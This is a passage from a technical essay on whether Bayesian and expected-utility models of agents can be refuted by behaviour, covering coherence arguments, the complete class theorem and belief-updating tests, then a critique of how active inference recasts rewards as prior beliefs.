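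The replies mostly accept the mathematics. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Every object maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the consequences it actually has and 0 to all others, but nobody means this when they call behavior goal-directed. The AI Impacts piece, as its title indicates, also resists Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence still creates some pressure toward goals.

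Whether behavior can refute the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility depends on what the utility is allowed to range over. Suppose someone pays a cent to swap an apple for a pear, another cent to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the original apple. If they care only about the fruit and money they end up with, and prefer more money to less, they would have done better by refusing all three trades. If their utility can depend on the whole history, the trades may be optimal because they enjoy trading. The three swaps therefore refute expected utility maximization over final outcomes but not over histories. So Shah's argument works against anyone who relies only on the statement that an agent maximizes *some* expected utility. It doesn't affect an argument that first gives reasons to think the agent cares about outcomes.

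### A test that works backwards

The losses are now 1 for either error, as they were originally, and only the doctor's beliefs vary. Reversing the test is optimal for a doctor who thinks it works backwards and is positive for 30% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. With half of the patients ill, this doctor puts the probability of illness at 0.27 after a positive test and 0.78 after a negative one, and so treats only after a negative one. The doctor expects to make a mistake with 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, but the actual rates are 80% and 70%.

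The doctor who treats only after an unclear result can be made optimal just as easily, although changing the loss alone could do this only by making the doctor indifferent between treating and not treating. The doctor need only believe that unclear results are common among ill patients and rare among healthy ones. More generally, for any rule that sometimes treats and sometimes doesn't, we can suppose the doctor thinks that the observations that lead to treatment turn up in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. With a prior of one half, the rule is optimal. For doctors who treat everyone or no one, an extreme prior is enough.

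Fixing the loss still rules out some choices. Suppose the doctor has a third option, to give a drug for some other illness, with a loss of 2 whether or not the patient is ill. No belief about patients or tests could make this the best choice. More generally, when an analyst knows an agent's preferences, including those over mixtures of actions, expected utility theory rules out strictly dominated choices. Zambrano (2005), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, credits the economist David Pearce with an early version of this result, from 1984. In the doctor's original problem, each of the two actions is right in one of the two states, so this restriction rules out neither.

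### Three wrong predictions in a row

In *Is everyone Bayes?*, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011) show that a series of choices need not expose bad beliefs, even with feedback after each choice. This may be surprising, since a doctor who sees hundreds of patients should eventually notice that the test doesn't work backwards. In their commentary on Matt Jones and Bradley Love's critique of Bayesian psychology, they note that people often assert that unconstrained Bayesian models fit all behavior but rarely justify it, and they sketch a proof.

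In their example, a person predicts on each of three trials whether the outcome will be 0 or 1, and sees the outcome before the next trial. The outcomes are 0, 0, 0, and the person predicts 1, 1, 1. The loss is the obvious one, since a correct prediction is better than an incorrect one, and all trials count equally. To find a prior, list the eight possible sequences in order, from 000 and 001 up to 110 and 111, and give the j-th sequence a weight of vⱼ. The person predicts 1 whenever the sequences that are still possible and have a 1 next outweigh those that have a 0 next. For the three predictions to be optimal, the weights must therefore satisfy

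v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ < v₅ + v₆ + v₇ + v₈, then v₁ + v₂ < v₃ + v₄, then v₁ < v₂.

The inequality signs went missing in the printed commentary, and an erratum by Speekenbrink and Shanks restored them. One solution is vⱼ = j:

| Trial | Outcomes so far | Weight on 0 next | Weight on 1 next | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.70 |
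| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

The weights sum to 36, so dividing each by 36 turns them into probabilities. The person is wrong every time, updates correctly by Bayes' rule after each mistake, and still has good reason to predict 1 again.

The same method works for any number of trials and for any complete plan, including what the person would have predicted after outcomes that never occurred. Suppose that, after each possible past, the person assigns probability 0.6 to the outcome they would predict next. Multiplying these probabilities along each sequence gives a prior over sequences for which the plan is optimal.

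This is consistent with the complete class theorem, even though the theorem ruled out some of the doctor's rules. In the prediction task, too, the loss and the likelihood are fixed, and only the prior is free. The state is the whole sequence, and each outcome reveals one more of its entries. Across the eight sequences, a person makes 24 predictions, and every plan gets exactly 12 of them wrong, because each past continues with a 0 in as many sequences as it continues with a 1. A plan that does better than another on one sequence must do worse on a different one, so no plan dominates any other, and every plan is admissible. The doctor's problem had only two states, and the error rates gave every patient with the same illness the same chances, whereas only the person's prior connects one trial to the next in the prediction task.

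### An umbrella for every forecast

Zambrano proves a similar result for an agent who acts forever. In his example, an analyst sees whether someone carries an umbrella each day and whether it rains, but knows nothing about the person's preferences or beliefs. The analyst can assign the person a utility of 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. The analyst can also assume that the person believed the chance of sun was 1/4 on each day they carried the umbrella and 3/4 on each day they left it at home. Every choice is then the best one given that day's belief. The beliefs don't have to be related to the weather, so even carrying an umbrella every day through a ten-year drought can count as optimal.

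A Bayesian should start with one prior and update it, and the general proof shows in three steps that daily forecasts chosen to match behavior can come from such a prior. It first pairs each action with a different condition of the environment, which requires at least as many conditions as actions, and sets utility to 1 when the two match. It then assigns each period a forecast that makes the observed action best. Finally, it uses a standard theorem of Kolmogorov's to join these forecasts into a single prior over infinite sequences of conditions, from which Bayes' rule recovers each forecast in turn. The person's actions affect neither the weather nor the forecasts, so the person never gains by giving up utility today for utility later. Choosing the best action each day is therefore the best plan overall, however much the person cares about the future.

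Zambrano excludes utilities that make the agent indifferent between all actions whatever happens, so the proof doesn't rely on a constant loss. He admits that many researchers already knew the result informally. He wrote it down to answer a common argument among economists, that expected utility theory should be abandoned because real behavior is inconsistent with it. A sequence of actions can be inconsistent with the theory only if we also make assumptions about what the agent wants or believes.

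### What subjects think the experimenter is doing

Laboratory experiments are supposed to supply such assumptions. In a common design, the experimenter describes two urns, one with 70% red balls and one with 30%, picks one with a coin toss, and reports that a ball drawn from it was red. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.7 that the experimenter picked the mostly red urn. A subject who says 0.55 seems to give the initial belief too much weight, and one who says 0.95 seems overconfident.

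Both conclusions assume that subjects believe the description. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that an analysis of laboratory data always tests the theory of updating together with the subjects' conjectures about how the experiment works. They prove that if those conjectures can be anything, "anything goes", meaning that standard updating is consistent with any behavior, including what looks like overconfidence or excessively sticky beliefs. The subject who says 0.55 might think that three reports in four are random noise, with red and blue equally likely. The one who says 0.95 might suspect that the experimenter nearly always shows a ball typical of the urn. Even a subject who becomes *less* confident in the mostly red urn after a red ball could be updating as a Bayesian if they expect a trick.

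Shmaya and Yariv show that standard updating has testable implications when the experimental procedure limits what subjects can plausibly conjecture, for example by generating the information during the experiment. A subject who watches someone draw the ball has less reason to think that the report of the draw is noise.

### A signal that never comes

In all of these arguments, the analyst has to guess people's beliefs. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, instead lets the analyst see exactly what a large number of people believe before and after they receive some information, which would seem to make Bayesian updating much easier to test. The people all start with the same prior, interpret signals in the same way and receive their signals independently. The analyst also knows how often each signal really occurs. The only thing the analyst doesn't know is how likely people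 *thought* the various signals were.

Let π be the prior and m the average of the observed posteriors. Molavi proves that the beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if there is a constant c such that

m(A) ≤ c π(A) for every event A.

With finitely many states, this condition only rules out people giving positive probability to a state they had thought impossible. If the prior gives every state positive probability, every distribution of posteriors satisfies the condition.

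Suppose a large group of doctors all initially think a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy. They then receive some information, and all end up 90% sure the patient is ill. This seems to violate Bayes' rule, because if doctors know they will be 90% sure whatever they learn, they should be 90% sure already.

But they may not have known. The condition m(A) ≤ c π(A) holds for c = 1.8, because 0.9 = 1.8 × 0.5. Molavi's proof then adds a signal that never actually occurs, and has people believe that it occurs with probability

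(c − 1)/c = 0.8/1.8 = 4/9

and that it would lead them to the posterior

(c π − m)/(c − 1) = (0.9 − 0.9, 0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = (0, 1),

where the first number is the probability that the patient is ill and the second that the patient is healthy. The doctors thus expected, with probability 4/9, a result that would have proved the patient healthy. With probability 5/9 they expected the result they all got, which leaves them 90% sure of illness. Averaging the two gives 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5, exactly the prior. Each doctor updated correctly and was wrong only about how often patients get the all-clear.

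Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating is observationally indistinguishable from Bayesian updating with a mistaken belief about signals, and doubts that observational data could ever test whether people are Bayesian. The argument doesn't involve losses or utilities, so even an analyst who has measured the prior and posterior directly, rather than inferring them from choices, can't reject Bayesian updating while the likelihood is left free.

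### Restrictions on beliefs about signals

Economists had earlier found stricter tests, and Molavi shows that these all rest on added assumptions about what people expect. If people know how often each signal occurs, the average posterior must equal the prior. If they may be wrong about the frequencies but expect exactly the signals that do occur, the prior must be a weighted average of the observed posteriors, with a positive weight on each. This is Shmaya and Yariv's condition. With two states, the prior must then lie strictly between the lowest and the highest posterior, unless nobody's beliefs change.

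The table applies these conditions to several groups of doctors. All numbers are probabilities of illness.

| Prior | Observed posteriors | Correct beliefs about signals | Wrong frequencies, right set of signals | Any beliefs about signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| 0.5 | 80% at 0.9, 20% at 0.1 | rejected (average 0.74) | consistent | consistent |
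| 0.5 | all at 0.9 | rejected | rejected | consistent |
| 0 | all at 0.9 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The posteriors don't determine which column to use. An analyst might ask people beforehand what they expect to learn. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) mention work by Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser that adds such forecasts to the data and identifies when the beliefs and forecasts jointly fit a Bayesian with a mistaken model. The doctors in the third row would have to say they expected an all-clear 44% of the time, and the explanation would fail if they gave a much lower figure.

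Noor and Yang object to letting the analyst invent whatever likelihood fits, and argue that explanations of this kind need some discipline. They propose one particular story, in which people don't fully trust the information they receive. A person who hears signal s from a source with stated likelihood σ uses instead

τ σ(s | θ) + (1 − τ) ρ(s | θ),

where τ is the degree of trust and ρ is what the person expects from a source that isn't what it claims to be. The same τ and ρ must serve for every stated likelihood, and this makes the story testable.

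Noor and Yang illustrate this with a text message asking for money. A relative would send one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so a person who fully trusts the messages and starts with a 0.5 probability of need should move to 0.67 in both. If the person assigns a 1% probability to the sender being a scammer, who always asks for money, the probability of real need is still 0.66 for the relative. For the acquaintance it is only 0.502, because a scam is much more likely than a genuine request. When a person fully trusts the source, making a signal rarer in all states by the same factor never changes the posterior, and an experimenter can check this directly. Noor and Yang note that several well-known non-Bayesian updating rules also have this property, so the check can distinguish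 distrust from those rules. They also report an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not completely confident in the stated source.

### Restrictions across trials

The prior in the prediction task could treat each trial as unrelated to the others. A natural restriction is *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, so 001, 010 and 100 are equally probable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person who regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable believes, in effect, that they are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias.

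Exchangeability does rule out some behavior. Seeing a 0 can't make a person with an exchangeable prior think that a 1 has become more likely. So someone who predicts 0, sees a 0 and then predicts 1, perhaps because a 1 seems "due", can't be Bayes-optimal under this restriction unless they are certain that the coin is fair, which makes every prediction equally good. The person who predicted 1, 1, 1 and saw 0, 0, 0 can still be Bayes-optimal, since they may be certain that 1 comes up 70% of the time.

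Zambrano finds that exchangeability alone doesn't restore empirical content in the umbrella example either, if the analyst still doesn't know the utilities. Suppose the person is certain that it rains on 30% of days. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 1 in the rain and 0.3 in the sun, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0.3 in the rain and 0.6 in the sun. Both actions then have an expected utility of 0.51, so any sequence of choices is optimal, even though the utilities are no longer trivial.

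To exclude this, Zambrano adds that the person must be open to every possible frequency of rain and learn from experience. Beliefs then converge to the true frequency, and the analyst could explain an arbitrary sequence of choices only with a utility function that depends on that frequency. But this only restricts behavior in the long run. A person whose initial belief is equivalent to having seen a hundred more 1s than 0s could predict 1 on a hundred trials in a row, see a 0 every time, and still be Bayes-optimal. An analyst with a finite experiment would also have to limit how strong the prior can be.

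### Several choices with the same beliefs

Another way to make the claim testable again is to observe a person making more than one choice before they learn anything new. According to the economist Larry Epstein, whom Zambrano cites, refuting expected utility theory takes choices from at least two different sets of options, made with the same beliefs. An analyst can always find a belief that fits a single choice, but that belief may not explain the second one.

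Savage derived his theory from axioms about preferences, and some of these axioms can be tested this way without guessing the prior. Ellsberg's best-known example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red), so no prior satisfies both. The choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a state where two options have the same outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. Here that state is drawing a yellow ball, when both bets in the first pair lose and both in the second win.

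The preferences have to be strict, because someone who thinks red and black equally likely is indifferent within each pair and could choose either way. An experimenter can test for strictness by adding a small bonus to the bets the person turned down and checking whether they still turn them down.

Choices at market prices can also refute the theory for every prior. Suppose a person can buy two securities, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The person is risk-averse and values money equally in both kinds of weather. If they buy more of the rain security when it costs twice as much as the other, they must think rain is at least twice as likely as no rain. If they buy more of the no-rain security when it costs twice as much as the rain security, they must think no rain is at least twice as likely as rain. No prior can explain both purchases if the person's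 beliefs stayed the same. *Decision making under uncertainty* (2019) measured violations of subjective expected utility in market settings, in the laboratory and in a large panel survey. The findings were the same in both, although the participants were very different. The size of the violations was correlated with financial literacy and income, but not with age.

These tests still assume that the analyst knows which states the person has in mind. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, notes that nobody can observe a person's state space, and recommends that an analyst who rejects the theory then check whether the person's choices would fit it under some other set of states. Choices in Ellsberg's urn problem can fit it if the person suspects that the experimenter will stock the urn after hearing the bet, with few black balls against a bet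 on black and few yellow ones against a bet on "red or yellow". Betting on red and on "black or yellow" is then sensible, because the chances of winning those two bets are 1/3 and 2/3 however the experimenter fills the urn. The experimenter could address this suspicion by sealing the urn first and then letting the person choose which of the two uncertain colors to treat as black in the bets.

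## How active inference turns costs into prior beliefs

Nearly all the agents discussed so far have had both beliefs and a loss or utility, even when an analyst invented one of the two to fit the agent's behavior. Agents in active inference have only beliefs. Each has a prior belief that it will be in certain states, and acts to make that belief come true. In this account, a person who is cold puts on a sweater because they expect to be warm.

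The neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London derived active inference from what he calls the *free energy principle*. Living things persist by staying within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 °C, so they must avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of their kind. According to the principle, they do this by keeping a quantity called variational free energy low.

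### Free energy in the doctor's case

A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution P(x, θ) over observations and their hidden causes. The doctor's prior and the error rates of the test together make one. The *surprisal* of an observation is −ln P(x), which grows as the observation becomes less probable. Calculating it means summing over every possible cause, and outside toy examples there are usually far too many. *Variational free energy* avoids that sum. For any belief q(θ) about the state, it is

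F(x, q) = Σ_θ q(θ) [ln q(θ) − ln P(x, θ)] = D[q(θ) ‖ P(θ | x)] − ln P(x).

Here D[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never lower than the surprisal, and equals it when q is the exact posterior.

If half of the patients are ill, a positive test has probability 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.60. A doctor who sees the result but still puts the probability of illness at 0.5 has a free energy of 0.71. Moving to the correct posterior of 0.73 lowers the free energy to 0.60, the lowest value that a change of belief can reach. Perception lowers free energy in this way, by adjusting q to the observation. Lowering it further requires action to get a different observation, one that is more probable under the model.

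### From a policy to a prior

In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) show how an agent of this kind can do what a reward-maximizing agent does. They start from a standard problem in control theory. The state now changes over time, and T(θ′ | θ, a) is the probability that action a in state θ leads to state θ′. Each state has a reward. A policy π picks an action π(θ) in each state, and the optimal policy collects the most total reward.

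They then discard the reward and give the agent a generative model in which the next state has the probability it would have under the optimal policy:

P(θ′ | θ) = T(θ′ | θ, π(θ)).

This model doesn't mention the agent's own actions. The agent simply takes it for granted that the world will move as the policy would have moved it. It infers the present state from its observations and uses the prior to form a belief q(θ′) about the next one. All it knows about its actions is which observations they tend to produce, written R(x′ | x, a). It picks the action that maximizes

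Σ_x′ R(x′ | x, a) Σ_θ′ q(θ′) ln P(x′ | θ′).

The agent looks for the observation that best fits the state it already predicted. Suppose the optimal policy is to walk left along a corridor to a door. The agent believes it is about to be one step further left, so stepping left gives it the least surprising view. Friston and colleagues conclude that its action is "exactly the same" as under the optimal policy.

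### What the construction needs from the policy

These steps don't depend on π being optimal. If we started from the policy that collects the *least* reward, the same substitution would give an agent that expects bad outcomes and brings them about. So the result that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy doesn't connect those beliefs with optimality. The substitution resembles Shah's utility over histories, with high prior probability in place of high utility.

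Writing down the prior also requires already having the policy, since π appears in the prior's definition. Someone therefore has to first solve the original problem, with its reward function. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference doesn't solve the control problem explicitly here.

Another model in the same paper removes this requirement. The agent represents its own future actions as hidden causes and has a prior only about the state it will end up in. In the example, a car must park partway up a hill but is too weak to drive straight there, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent's prior is that the car will finish at the parking place with zero velocity, and the agent infers which of five levels of acceleration to apply at each moment. No one needs to know the route in advance, but the modeler still supplies the destination, which would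 otherwise have been the reward.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The claim that the agent acts as the policy does holds when the world is deterministic and observations identify the state. The policy's action then leads to one state, the agent is certain of that state, and an action that produces it gets the highest score.

When outcomes are random, the two agents can behave differently. In an example that is not from the paper, the policy's action leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B with probability 0.3, while another action always leads to A. State A has a reward of 1 and state B a reward of 10, so the policy's action is optimal, with an expected reward of 3.7 against 1 for the other. The active inference agent's prior therefore gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3.

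We can now calculate how well each action's results agree with the prior on average, by multiplying the probability that the action gives each state by the probability that the prior gives it:

- for the policy's action, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58
- for the other action, 1 × 0.7 = 0.70

The agent chooses the other action and gives up its chance of reaching B. The formula in the paper ranks the actions in the same order. If the agent's model allows a 1% chance that an observation misidentifies the state, the policy's action scores −1.94 and the other scores −1.39. The agent seeks the outcome its prior makes most probable and has no reason to reproduce the spread of outcomes.

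With a different prior, one that makes it certain of reaching B, the agent would choose the same action as the policy, because that action would have an agreement of 0.3 and the other would have 0. But the policy reaches A more often than B, so this prior is no longer a forecast of the policy's outcomes and functions as a reward for B.

There are some actions that no prior can make this kind of agent strictly prefer. The score is an average over an action's outcomes, so an action whose outcomes are a mixture of two others' can at best tie with them. If one action leads to A, another to B, and a third to either with equal probability, the third always scores halfway between the other two. An agent that maximizes expected reward has the same limitation, so this doesn't count against the claim about *optimal* policies.

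### The appeal to the complete class theorem

Friston and colleagues relate their construction to the complete class theorem. In their summary, any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. They add that this pair may not be unique, because different pairs can produce the same decisions. They write that replacing costs with priors resolves this duality "in one sense".

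This summary of the complete class theorem is weaker than the theorem itself, because it lets the cost vary while the theorem holds it fixed. The construction doesn't rely on either version. It gets its prior by copying the policy's transitions, so it doesn't check whether one policy dominates another or use a separating plane.

The two priors are also about different things. In the complete class theorem, the prior gives the probability of facts the decision maker can't affect, such as whether a patient is ill. The prior in the construction is about what will happen next, including the results of the agent's own behavior. For the doctor who treats everyone, this prior would be the belief that patients with negative tests will get a prescription.

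This doctor shows in what sense the duality is resolved. The doctor's policy and the prior over what happens next are the same whether the doctor thinks nearly everyone is ill or dreads missing a case. Writing costs as prior beliefs is a convention that leaves a single description, but that description no longer shows which explanation was right. It would therefore be a poor guide to what the doctor will do after moving to a district where the illness is rare.

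### What proponents gain

Friston and colleagues want to drop value functions because they regard the usual account as circular. It says that optimal behavior maximizes value, then defines value as whatever optimal behavior maximizes. Prior beliefs, by contrast, can be explained by their history. An organism learns them from experience, and over longer periods natural selection may favor some generative models over others. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) goes further, arguing that the value of a state is a consequence of behavior, not its cause, since "valuable" is just a label for states that an agent often occupies.

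This answers the charge of circularity only if someone traces where a particular prior came from. Otherwise, the explanation is still circular, because the prior is inferred from the same behavior it is supposed to explain. Reward functions can have a history too, since evolution could equally have shaped what an animal finds rewarding.

A more specific argument is that an agent that always moves to states of higher value can never move in a circle. If value is pictured as height on a map, the agent would have to climb at every step and still return to the height where it began. Friston and colleagues point out that nearly every real movement, including walking and handwriting, has such a rotating part. A prior can specify the circle directly, with B following A, C following B, and A following C.

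The argument is correct for a value function of those states, but a modeler can choose other states. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, note that a reward for moving from one state to another becomes an ordinary reward on states if each new state also records the previous state and action. For example, an agent rewarded only for moving from A to B, B to C and C to A will cycle in that direction. So priors over transitions are more expressive than rewards on places, but no more expressive than rewards on transitions.

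### Goals and information on one scale

Proponents most often argue that active inference combines the pursuit of goals with the search for information. An agent that only collects reward seems to need a separate bonus for curiosity, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

The 2013 paper by Friston and colleagues moves toward a solution with a new prior. The agent believes that it will act so as to bring the states it can reach as close as possible to the states it expects to occupy. Later work usually adds a term for uninformative observations and calls the total *expected free energy*:

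G(a) = D[Q(θ | a) ‖ C(θ)] + Σ_θ Q(θ | a) H[P(x | θ)].

Q(θ | a) is the agent's prediction of the state that action a will lead to. C(θ) is a *target distribution* that gives high probability to the states the agent prefers. The last term, called *ambiguity*, averages the entropy H of the observations in each state, so it is large when the agent would learn little about which state it is in. Both terms are in the same units, so their relative weight isn't a separate parameter.

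This objective also handles the example of states A and B. If C gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the policy's action has a divergence of 0 and the action that always leads to A has a divergence of 0.36, so the agent now chooses as the policy does. The divergence equals the average surprisal under C minus the entropy of the predicted states, and the 2012 rule lacked this entropy term. But the agent now prefers a gamble between A and B to the certainty of A, even though C ranks A above B. Such a target distribution is a goal about how often each state occurs, which differs from a utility that ranks the states.

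The usual demonstration is a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that minimizes expected free energy with one that maximizes expected reward. They find that the first goes to the cue and then to the reward, while the second has no preference about where to go first.

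In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) argues that demonstrations like this don't show a defect in expected utility. In an earlier version of the maze, an agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. With payoffs of 1 and −1, guessing yields 0 on average and fetching the cue first yields 1, so expected reward alone gives an agent that plans both moves enough reason to fetch the cue. In the version that Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues use, the agent can correct a wrong guess on its second move. Guessing yields a total of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and fetching the cue yields 1 for certain. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent, but any agent with diminishing marginal utility prefers the cue.

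Da Costa and colleagues accept that small changes to the rewards would produce the same choices, for example counting a loss of $1,000 as −1,001. They object that nothing determines whether the loss should count as −1,001 or −1,005, and that this will matter in more complex settings. Kuhn replies that economists have long studied nonlinear utility functions like this, so using one is not ad hoc.

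Kuhn adds a case where active inference is insensitive to risk. A paraglider can try a mountain 1 km high, with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance, and otherwise ends up in a chasm at height 0. Both options have an average height of 0.6 km and the same outcome entropy. An active inference agent whose preferences follow height is therefore indifferent, whereas a risk-averse person takes the lower mountain. A defender could get the risk-averse answer by letting C follow a concave function of height. But then the modeler has to choose how concave to make it, which was the objection to adjusting rewards.

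### When active inference maximizes reward

Da Costa and colleagues give a precise account of how a reward function R becomes a target distribution:

C(θ) ∝ exp(β R(θ)), so that −ln C(θ) = −β R(θ) + constant.

The surprisal of a state under C is its cost, up to scale and a constant. The number β sets how strongly the agent favors rewarding states. A state whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable under C when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 10. As β grows without bound, all the probability under C concentrates on the states with the highest reward.

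In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward and observations reveal the state, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states, which proponents describe as keeping its options open. The proofs assume that the agent knows how the world works and what is rewarding. If it can't observe the state directly, they also assume that it infers the state exactly.

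Even then, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose optimally only when it plans a single step ahead. It evaluates fixed sequences of actions, but an agent can often do better by seeing what happens before deciding what to do next. Suppose half of a doctor's patients need an operation and a perfect scan shows which ones. The doctor can order the scan, or skip it and prescribe a drug that works for 60% of patients. "Scan, then operate" and "scan, then don't operate" are each right for half of the patients. An agent that compares fixed sequences by expected reward will therefore choose the drug, even though scanning and then acting on the result would be right every time.

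A recursive version called *sophisticated inference* corrects this by evaluating each action on the assumption that the agent will also choose well at every later step, given what it has observed by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of steps, this version coincides as β grows without bound with backward induction, the standard method of working back from the last decision to the first.

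*Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the paper that introduced this version, contrasts it with a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the agent also plans for what it will learn. The paper describes the rewards in that approach as arbitrary, and says expected free energy can be motivated from first principles. The exponential formula weakens this contrast because it turns every reward function, however arbitrary, into a target distribution, and first principles don't determine which of these distributions a modeler should use.

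### The claim that every agent fits

Da Costa and colleagues (2024) go further and call active inference universal, meaning that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. They make two mild assumptions. The agent and its surroundings must form a random process with a countable number of possible histories, and a sufficiently detailed description of the surroundings must determine what the agent observes and does.

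The derivation begins with the probability of everything that could happen to the agent and its surroundings. Let h be the past, a the agent's future actions, θ the full course of events outside the agent, and x everything the agent observes. The result is

−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(θ | a, h) − ln P(θ, x | h)],

where the average is over what would happen if the agent took actions a. The right-hand side is the expected free energy, so the agent is more likely to take actions for which it is low. The proof uses the ordinary rules of probability. It splits P(a | h) into parts, and two of the parts vanish because the outside events already determine the observations and the actions.

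P(θ, x | h) is the probability of what will happen, given the past and the agent's usual behavior. Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as the agent's preferences, which gives the equation its psychological meaning. Suppose a doctor treats 80% of patients, and the events outside the doctor include whether each patient gets the drug. The expected free energy is then −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for treating and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for not treating. Explaining the doctor's behavior by the lower expected free energy of treating is circular, because that value is lower as a result of the doctor treating more often. A doctor who treated 20% of patients would fit the equation equally well, with the two numbers swapped.

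*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) takes a similar step. It states that any system that settles into a steady state will *appear* to behave Bayes-optimally, where the loss is the negative log evidence for the system's own generative model. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) likewise derives a system's preferences from the overall distribution of what it senses over time. These are as-if claims, and they are guaranteed to fit because the preferences come from the behavior itself. Proponents have extended such claims to neural networks and to mental disorders, and critics ask whether anything could refute them.

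In a simulation, by contrast, researchers write down C before the active inference agent acts, and the agent may then fail to behave like the person or animal they had in mind. The universality result doesn't guarantee that a particular C will produce the intended behavior.

### Preferences in recent versions

Work from 2025 and 2026 tends to treat the agent's preferences as a separate part of the model. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) simulates an agent that searches for food. The agent's target distribution gives all states the same probability, except those where it has run out of energy, which get a low probability. The modelers chose this target to build in as little structure as possible, but the low probability is easy to read as a penalty for starving.

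In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues argue that an agent's preferences are not part of its generative model. The model already implies how probable each observation is, which generally differs from how much the agent wants to see it. They therefore use two distributions, a forecast of what will happen and a target for what the agent wants, and point out that some earlier papers used the same symbol for both. The 2012 construction depended on using one distribution for both purposes.

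Champion and colleagues also find that the usual formulas restrict which preferences an agent can have. Most versions assume that each state produces observations with the same probabilities in the target as in the forecast. The doctor's test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so any target over states implies between 30% and 80% positive results. Such a model cannot represent a preference for seeing 10% positive results. They add that the literature has no single agreed definition of expected free energy from which the various formulas follow.

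It is also unclear how expected free energy relates to the free energy that perception minimizes. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) presents expected free energy as the agent's prior over sequences of actions, and notes continuing debate about whether that choice is principled. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) try to bring both under one objective. They give the generative model a prior for preferred states and a set of "epistemic" priors that favor informative actions. Minimizing ordinary variational free energy then yields plans with low expected free energy, while also penalizing complexity.

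The epistemic priors differ from everyday beliefs. One of them, for example, makes a plan more probable the less certain the agent is about which future states would follow from it. De Vries and colleagues choose these priors so that the terms of expected free energy appear in the result. This turns curiosity into a prior, as was done with costs in 2012. The theorem shows that a single inference procedure can handle both, which may help engineers, but it can't show that an agent *should* value information as much as these priors imply.

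*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) separates active inference from the free energy principle. Kenny keeps the idea that actions fulfill predictions about future sensations, and has the agent choose the plan whose predicted states diverge least from a preference distribution. This requires neither expected free energy nor the physics behind the free energy principle. The agent is given the preference distribution as part of the task. In a more elaborate version, the agent has a model of its own habits of action, which determine the states it visits most often in the long run. Kenny notes that these states would match the preferred ones only if someone trained the model on suitable data.

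## Neural networks and mental disorders described as Bayes-optimal

Proponents of active inference have cited the complete class theorem to describe networks of neurons and people with mental disorders as Bayes-optimal. They have also explicitly matched a neuronal network to a Bayesian model and used the match to predict how living cells learn. For mental disorders, they often argue only that a suitable prior must exist.

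### A neuron that applies Bayes' rule

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, study networks with two layers. The middle layer receives the input and also feeds back into itself, and the output layer chooses actions. They make three assumptions:

- Neural activity and connection strengths both change by gradient descent on the same cost function, which means that they move in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.
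- Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and its activity settles at an S-shaped function of the total, between 0 and 1.
- A chemical signal, perhaps dopamine, strengthens or weakens connections after a delay, depending on how past actions turned out.

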